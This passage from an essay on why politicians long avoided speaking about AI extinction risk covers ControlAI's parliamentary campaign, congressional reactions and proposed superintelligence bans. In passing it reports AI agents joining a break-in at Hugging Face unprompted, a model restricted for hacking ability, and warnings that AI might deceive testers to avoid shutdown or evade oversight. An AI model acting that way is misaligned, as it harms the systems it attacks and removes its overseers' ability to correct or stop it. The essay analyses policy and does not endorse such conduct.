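If lack of time explains the silence, officials should have neglected all remote dangers about equally, and they largely did. Britain's national risk assessment underrated pandemics too, and Nathan and Hyams attribute much of the neglect to crowded agendas. Segerie's imagined chief of staff has "twenty other priorities". Officials also have to give time to whoever asks for it. Segerie cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

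Lack of time is a poor explanation for the silence of people whose job was to think about AI, such as the peers who reported on it in 2018, because they had the time and used it on other subjects.

Having nothing to propose may have held officials back more. Even Owen Cotton-Barratt advised MPs in 2016 not to attempt definitive answers yet. A minister who warned of a danger to humanity without proposing a response would have looked weak even if everybody believed her. The critic Richard Ngo, whom Segerie cites, thinks raising alarm without concrete proposals does harm because people's energy goes into things like founding rival AI companies. Segerie partly agrees but says advocates now have plenty of proposals, such as enforcing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

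If officials were silent because they had no remedy to offer, they should have spoken up more as remedies appeared, and after 2023 they did. But the timing fits the other explanations just as well. Even in September 2026, people disagreed about whether new measures were necessary. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", while Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when existing laws would do.

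Other officials often talked about AI, but they focused on the harm it was already doing. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, welcomed Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in a statement that highlighted research, innovation and the fight against "AI-enabled discrimination". These were among the priorities he had given the White House earlier that year. In February 2024 he told Axios (2024) he was confident that the Senate's plan for regulating AI would reflect its discussions of equity and civil rights.

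Booker spoke openly about AI and chose to talk about discrimination. That choice doesn't show what he thought about extinction. A senator who worried about superintelligence but didn't want to say so would also find discrimination a comfortable subject, though nothing in Booker's statements suggests that he had this worry.

Janet Haven, of the research institute Data & Society, explained the reasoning behind this order of priorities to senators in writing. She argued that politicians who acted to prevent nuclear war in the last century had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people and societies. She saw no equivalent evidence that an existential threat from AI deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention". She accepted that a doomsday was possible but still wanted policy to deal with what was hurting Americans now. The AI Now Institute goes further and says that the promise of AGI gives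 governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while present systems do damage. If so, some officials found talk of AGI convenient rather than embarrassing.

### Was it reasonable to stay away from the subject?

An official cannot investigate every alarming story. Suppose that a ministry receives 500 warnings in a year, of which ten are sound, and that 60% of the unsound warnings resemble the plot of a film but only 20% of the sound ones do. An official who discards every warning that resembles a film will discard 294 false warnings and two true ones. If the real figures were similar, this rule would save her staff months of work and lose few sound warnings, and it would be unfair to call her cowardly or foolish for using it.

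Several critics think that warnings of AI catastrophe should be dismissed. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that AI executives who claim their products could end civilisation rely "more on the popular images of Terminator and The Matrix than on facts". He believes they did this in 2023 to draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, which lawmakers were then preparing to regulate. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning of extinction, the columnist Steven Greenhut began his reply, *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), with dystopian films and bunkers.

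Kayser-Bril is less reliable on the earlier history. He says that American government documents from about 2016 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but the White House report of October 2016 named human extinction as the worst outcome. He also suspects that politicians found stories about existential risk easier to relate to than statistical bias. If he is right, the films were making politicians more receptive to the warning by 2023.

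Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more careful case. They searched two large databases of academic journals for work on existential risk from AI, found 233 items, and read 81 closely after removing duplicates and marginal papers. Many of the claims were bold and poorly supported. They borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of arguments that begin with an "if" and soon treat it as settled. For example, an author supposes that a machine might one day improve itself, then discusses what governments must do about the machine as if it were certain to exist. They also ask whether these are what the scholar Brock calls "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. Critics say these worries take attention and money away from addressing the power of large technology companies and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

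Many of the 81 papers define dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience. A machine could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction without being conscious, so Bareis and colleagues are partly criticising a weak version of the argument. They also left out books, blogs and anything outside the two databases, although they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in those excluded sources. But a parliamentary researcher who looked up the subject would probably have started with the same journals, and could have been unimpressed for good reasons.

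Dismissing warnings that resemble fiction works only if true warnings resemble it less often than false ones do. That is plausible for familiar dangers such as floods, where a sound warning describes something like the last flood. But nobody has seen a machine more capable than people in nearly every field, so a warning about one will remind listeners of a film whether it is true or false. If true and false warnings about new dangers resemble fiction equally often, noticing the resemblance shouldn't change an official's estimate, and a warning that had a 2% chance of being sound still has a 2% chance.

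In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jeffrey Goldberg, who presents *Washington Week* on PBS, told viewers that no human had asked the agents to do it, then reminded them of Arnold Schwarzenegger as the Terminator. An official who had rejected a forecast of such an attack because it sounded like a film would have been wrong, though the attack doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

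An official could have filtered warnings better, with little extra effort, by asking who was giving them. From 2015 those people included Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. If she had then asked other experts about the danger, many would have told her what Nick Jennings told MPs in 2016, that nobody in the room would live to see it. She might then have decided to do nothing, as Obama did, which would have been defensible. So the defence works much better for officials who asked and were not persuaded than for those who heard the word "superintelligence", thought of a film and asked nobody.

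### Ridicule that turns into ignorance

More than one explanation in the table can apply to the same official, because one can cause another. An official who smiles at a briefing's title in 2016 and puts it aside will not learn the argument. If an interviewer asks her about it four years later, she will truthfully say that she has never looked into it, and the interviewer will record ignorance as the explanation.

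The same thing can happen before a warning reaches her. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for international limits on dangerous AI, but the text named no specific risk. The drafters feared that senior officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named a risk they doubted. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own letter, but it had once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. According to Segerie, almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about existential risk obscure it in public. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that some people advised ControlAI to stick to "current issues" when it planned to talk to lawmakers about extinction.

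Officials who read such letters stay uninformed because someone else feared their reaction. Not all of that fear is about science fiction. The ten organisations had a broader worry about disagreement, and they may have been right about their audience.

An official has to pass several stages before she speaks, so the effects of the causes multiply. Suppose that 40% of officials have heard the argument properly, a quarter of those believe it, a fifth of the believers have the time and a proposal to make, and fear of ridicule silences half of those who remain. Then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so one official in 100 speaks. Without the fear, two in 100 would. If ridicule had also kept half of the potential listeners from hearing the argument, removing ridicule entirely would raise the number to four.

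In that invented parliament, fear of ridicule silenced three of the four officials who would otherwise have spoken, but 96 in 100 would have said nothing even without that fear.

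## Has it become safer to speak openly since 2023?

If fear of ridicule kept worried officials quiet, they should have started to talk once ridicule became less likely. The extinction statement of May 2023, Rishi Sunak's speeches and the Bletchley Park summit made AI catastrophe easier to mention, and many more politicians have mentioned it since. But AI also improved greatly over the same period, so some of these politicians may have only recently become worried. Their earlier beliefs, the wording of their warnings, and events in the weeks before they spoke can help show whether they had previously been afraid to speak or were newly worried.

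### ControlAI and the British parliamentarians

The most detailed record comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It began with no contacts in the British Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126, and the other 14 were for staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were peers, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

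ControlAI asked each of them to sign a statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories also ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

When García Martínez first showed the statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and at times she believed them. But García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025, about one in three of the roughly 70 parliamentarians she had met had signed. The list of signatories passed 100 names in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026.

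That early advice is good evidence that people in Parliament expected the word "extinction" to hurt a politician who used it. As García Martínez recalls it, her advisers wrongly predicted how their colleagues would react, but did not call extinction nonsense. Carpenter's disarmament campaigners seem to have overestimated the harm of mockery in the same way. But García Martínez doesn't say how many people she asked, and some of them may have meant that members would disbelieve the warning rather than be embarrassed by it.

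The first signatures were the hardest to get. She thinks this was partly because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. After about ten people had signed, the list grew steadily to 40 or 50. Recruiting then became easier, as supporters introduced her to colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. Granovetter's threshold model predicts roughly this pattern, but practice could also explain it, since she kept improving her explanation.

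Recruiting became easier, judging by a later assessment by the pseudonymous lgonza and a co-writer. It put ControlAI's success rate at 48.5% by May 2026, excluding politicians who already supported the cause before a meeting. The group had held about 160 meetings by then. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, the rate among later ones must have been a little over 60%. Even if all the meetings were first briefings, they would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so more than 40 people apparently signed without a briefing to persuade them. The two writers attribute five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the others had presumably heard about the campaign from colleagues.

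The list grew more slowly after December 2025, though. It gained only about 25 names in the next five months, or five a month, compared with seven or eight a month in the campaign's first year, even though García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. By then ControlAI had begun to ask supporters for a ban and may have spent less time on new signatures. Still, if a cascade was under way, it slowed when about 9% of British parliamentarians had signed.

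### What a signature meant

Most of the people who signed were very unlikely to have been hiding a worry about superintelligence. García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of the first 70 or so parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking ChatGPT for help with things like speeches. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The briefing probably created their worry, so their earlier silence is better evidence that they didn't know about the risk than that they were afraid to discuss it.

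They were also an unusual group, because parliamentarians who thought the subject absurd could decline the meeting. Those who came were polite, but García Martínez warns that lawmakers rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so she judges a meeting by whether it leads to a signature or an introduction. ControlAI is reporting on its own success, but signatures are public and outsiders can check them, unlike the private praise Soares has described.

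The wording of the statement made it safer to sign. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, which is accurate even if they are all mistaken. García Martínez also attributes the warning to others in meetings. If she said herself that AI could cause extinction, a lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it. Instead she hands over the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, and lawmakers sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it. An MP facing a hostile journalist can point to the same names.

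The request at the end was also fairly safe for Labour members who signed, because it asked the government to do what their party had already said it would do. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between MPs and peers, whose chambers are roughly similar in size. Peers are unelected, so they should have signed much more readily than MPs if fear of voters and newspapers were the main obstacle. ControlAI had briefed slightly more MPs than peers, so peers may have been a little more willing to sign, but the difference is small.

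lgonza and the co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, four of which sought support from national legislators for a definite position or cause over a limited period. The monthly rates below follow from their figures, with ControlAI's own included.

| Campaign | Legislators who signed | Time | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
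| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |

The comparison is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest they found. However, the People's Pledge signed up only MPs, while about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, so ControlAI recruited MPs at less than half the speed of the People's Pledge. The People's Pledge had strong public support and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask was faster overall, but it had far more staff and asked supporters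 only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which was an easier request.

ControlAI kept pace with campaigns for respectable causes, even though its subject was unfamiliar and it had about three people working on Parliament. This means that by 2025 the stigma attached to AI catastrophe was too weak to stop a small group of strangers from persuading dozens of legislators. Nobody ran a similar campaign in 2018, so there is no earlier result to compare this with.

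### From signatures to speeches

Some of the signatories later said much more than the statement did. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax told the Lords that superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with help from ControlAI.

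In September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that ControlAI drew up the bill and that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

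A former minister can ask for a ban without contradicting colleagues in government or losing a job, so the letter is some evidence that speaking was still easier for people with less to lose. Serving ministers were more guarded, and only some of their answers used the word "superintelligence". In February, in an answer about superintelligence, Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). In late September the government answered a question about the dangers of superintelligence without using the word, mentioning "serious risks" and international cooperation (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government that opposes a ban has an ordinary reason to be vague, because repeating the questioner's language would make its refusal sound worse.

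### Congress

The number of American legislators willing to discuss the subject has also grown. Segerie, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, or about 7%. In a later comment he gives the number as 39, of whom 18 were Republicans and 21 Democrats. The count comes from a tracker by the AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall now works.

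Segerie says that there were only a handful of such members of Congress in early 2023 and that the number has doubled about every five and a half months. The two claims can't both be true of the whole period. If a handful means four, the number has doubled a little more than three times in about 40 months, or roughly once a year. At his rate, four members would have become more than 600, more than Congress has. That rate may describe only the last year or two.

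Discussing AGI also doesn't always mean warning about catastrophe. A separate survey, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, and two of them, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned only about losing a race to China. One AI model searched for each member's statements and another scored them, and the survey warns that the results are noisy. The scores showed no split between left and right. Some members of each party spoke about AGI but most did not, so party discipline probably doesn't explain the silence.

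On 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a discussion that began with chatbots in federal offices and fake pornography and soon turned to much darker subjects. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set rules and that in ten years "the house is on fire".

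Crane prefaced his question by saying he recognised that AI was not going anywhere. He did not apologise for sounding like a film, so he seems to have been more worried about sounding like an enemy of technology. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was the only person in the account who mentioned science fiction, and he meant it as praise. He told a panellist that an automated factory was the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

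Robert Atkinson, whose think tank had given its Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI ten years earlier, was on the panel. He told the members that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research". In 2016 he had complained that doomsday scenarios would reduce support for research.

That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) also reported that more members wanted legislation after the warnings.

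Bernie Sanders had already called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It had little chance in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But Sanders clearly thought the subject could win votes, or at least not lose them. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

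His opponents mostly argued about the effects of the bill. Atkinson's think tank called it a "profound mistake" that would help China and leave the risks in place, according to TheWrap. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use had the traits the bill would ban. Neither objection relied on a comparison with films. But some mockery continued. Steven Greenhut had answered Coxon that autumn by invoking terminators and bunkers. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials also dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as another round of panic about data centres.

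A warning about extinction could still damage the person who gave it. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee told Solender that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility, and that Coxon was wrong. A lobbyist or junior member who heard this would have a reason to be careful around that lawmaker. But the lawmaker would say it only anonymously, so by then at least one powerful politician found it safer to doubt the danger in private than in public. Orlowski had claimed the same about Westminster in 2023, on similar evidence.

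### "Not science fiction"

Even politicians who spoke openly often expected listeners to think of science fiction films. In the summer of 2025 Sanders told Gizmodo that "this is not science fiction" before describing how machines might come to control people. An unnamed American legislator told a committee that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction", according to *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of quotations on Soares and Yudkowsky's publicity site.

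Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was even more careful. In October 2025 he used his annual speech on threats to the country to raise future risks from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was on the whole an optimist about technology. The House of Lords Library quotes the passage in full. Insurance Journal (2025) still introduced the speech by recalling the self-aware machine in the *Terminator* films.

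These statements suggest that the comparison still bothered people, but they are weak evidence that it still kept anyone quiet. McCallum gave the warning in one of the most closely watched speeches of his year. Lord Fairfax then quoted it in the question for his debate, leaving out the sentence about Hollywood. A peer who wanted to talk about loss of control could now cite the head of MI5 instead of relying on a philosopher or an entrepreneur. The disclaimer may also have made the warning easier to quote.

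Other politicians used the films instead of disowning them. At a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes the hearing and presents this as a literal warning. Members at the hearing took the subject seriously. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. That summer another legislator attacked a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, refusing to vote for "the development of skynet". In 2016, Graham Stringer had apologised for using the same name.

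Two exchanges with Republicans are harder to interpret. In January 2025 Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Soares, writing for MIRI, recalls that Cruz seemed rather dismissive. Later that year, after JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes control, an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if that began to happen. The interviewer took care to say that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought both exchanges were bad signs, but he was pleased that the two politicians were thinking about the danger at all.

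Vance's interviewer was the one who worried about Skynet. Vance treated the question as an ordinary strategic problem, and his doubts about a pause concerned China.

Since 2023, politicians have relied on experts more than on disclaimers to protect themselves. Sanders attributed the fear to "very, very knowledgeable people". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". His colleague Peter Kyle went further at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He cited the International AI Safety Report, then said himself that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic. Citing experts protects a politician from ridicule, but anyone without technical training should do it anyway, so it doesn't show that these politicians were afraid. They also had expert support that earlier politicians lacked. In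 2016, a minister could cite Stephen Hawking, but not the heads of the leading AI companies or a report that 30 countries had commissioned.

### Campaigners who still leave it out

Some organisations that campaign for AI safety remain more cautious than the politicians they address. Segerie says this of almost all the think tanks he knows, including his own. He also regrets that a campaign for international "red lines" on AI removed its detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ. Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI's campaign and a frequent critic of such caution, complained in October 2025 that an update to the International AI Safety Report left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control.

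Segerie's caution has more to do with CeSIA's reputation than with films. Diplomatic and technical bodies invite CeSIA partly because it seems like a serious institution, and he believes that pure advocacy groups hit a "glass ceiling" there. By July 2026 he thought that recent statements and new AI models had made it much less risky to speak frankly. But he also wanted a way for civil servants and company employees to sign joint statements anonymously, which suggests he thought some of them still didn't feel free to speak.

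Few submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue mentioned extinction, which Segerie also attributes to self-censorship. But most of the organisations were not known to be worried about extinction, and many may have left it out because they work on other subjects, such as education or labour.

Some of the submissions that raised loss of control more broadly came from official bodies outside the West, even though Dean Ball describes the subject as faintly discrediting. The African Union warned that AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. South Korea's government-run AI Safety Institute wrote that some risks may reach a point after which regulation no longer works. The Korean text is abstract and cautious, but the African Union's is blunter than most submissions from Western think tanks.

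### Plain words or mild ones

Campaigners who agree about the danger disagree about whether to state it openly. Soares argues that if someone talks about extinction as though it were shameful to believe in it, listeners will treat the belief as shameful too. He distinguishes this from tone, since he thinks a speaker can state an alarming belief politely or put people off a sound one by being arrogant.

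He makes a similar argument about SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed. One of its drafters thought milder wording might have saved it. The bill more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. A politician who heard that AI might kill everyone, and then saw that the bill asked for annual reports, could reasonably suspect that the sponsors didn't believe their own warning or wanted something else.

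ControlAI's experience supports Soares on one point. Its first advisers said that no politician would sign a statement about extinction, and more than 100 did. When García Martínez gets such advice, she asks how many people it comes from, and she is slow to change a central message because of a few of them. But she had no milder statement to compare with this one, and more parliamentarians might have signed a version without the word "extinction". When Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages, warnings of existential risk were the least effective, although they tested members of the public who had no one in the room to explain the warning.

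Soares and the drafter may both be partly right, because campaigners choose separately how to describe the danger and how much to demand. SB 1047 was cautious in both respects. ControlAI's original statement named extinction but asked only for regulation the government had already promised. Sanders's bill describes superintelligence as a threat to humanity and demands a ban. A more modest bill has support from both parties in Congress. Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it to require developers to build in a "kill switch". Blunt language has helped persuade politicians to join a campaign, but none of these American or British proposals has become law, so nobody knows how much it helps or hurts in a legislative vote.

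García Martínez also found that frightening people was not enough. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do, because someone could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up practical steps earlier. An official who agrees about the danger but doesn't know what to do about it may stay quiet, even if they aren't embarrassed to say "extinction".

Politicians who ask for strong AI rules now also risk industry spending against them, which an ambitious legislator might fear more than ridicule. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 American elections against politicians they considered unsupportive of AI. One reader of Segerie's post cites Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and then ran for Congress. According to this reader, the industry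 campaigned openly against Bores and he lost, although by less than forecasters had expected.

### Less stigma or better AI?

ControlAI had collected the first 100 British signatures by December 2025. That was before Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so these 2026 incidents cannot explain the signatures. García Martínez names two earlier outside causes. Deepfakes, especially sexual ones, had led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing laws were adequate, and AI was changing visibly enough to make the issue feel immediate. She was startled herself when she first saw a self-driving car in her street.

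In the United States, the incidents seem to have mattered more. Many members at the April roundtable were openly anxious about Mythos. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked that autumn's proposals to the recent cyberattacks and to fears that developers were losing control. In Britain, the Labour peer Luciana Berger told Ahmed that she couldn't believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find the attack on Hugging Face. That month, Sobel called the attack an "early warning shot" for governments.

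But officials can accept after an incident that AI systems can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and still find the idea of extinction absurd. In Segerie's meetings with ministers' advisers, Mythos made people more concerned about cyberattacks, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. He usually had to assure them that the trend was real.

Coxon's resignation is a better test, because it changed nothing about what AI could do. Dozens of members of Congress responded within three days, whereas it had taken more than three years for about 40 to mention AGI or loss of control at all. Many of them must have been ready to speak and needed only an occasion. Some may have feared ridicule until an insider gave up his equity to warn them. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier, and others may still have been taking it in. There was also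 an election in November. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, responded to the resignation by saying that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. That criticism would have been politically useful even to a Democrat who had never thought about extinction.

Better AI and less stigma are also hard to separate because better AI helps reduce the stigma. An official who warned in 2016 that AI agents might break into a company on their own would have sounded as if she were describing a film, but after July 2026 she could cite a news report. Segerie also cites YouGov polls in which the share of people who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. More people then agreed with a politician who warned about AI, and in Kuran's model that counts as a gain in reputation. This would make it easier to speak even if the films seemed as silly as before.

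If self-censorship had kept officials quiet, some of the new speakers should be able to show that they were worried before they spoke. None of the members Solender quotes in September 2026 said they had hidden such a worry. The best-known among them had already spoken publicly, Lieu in 2023 and Sanders by 2025. In Britain, most of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed had known too little about AI to have been hiding much concern about it. The legislators who privately praised Soares's book in 2025 are the most likely exceptions, but he has not named them, so nobody can check whether they were among those who called for action a year later.
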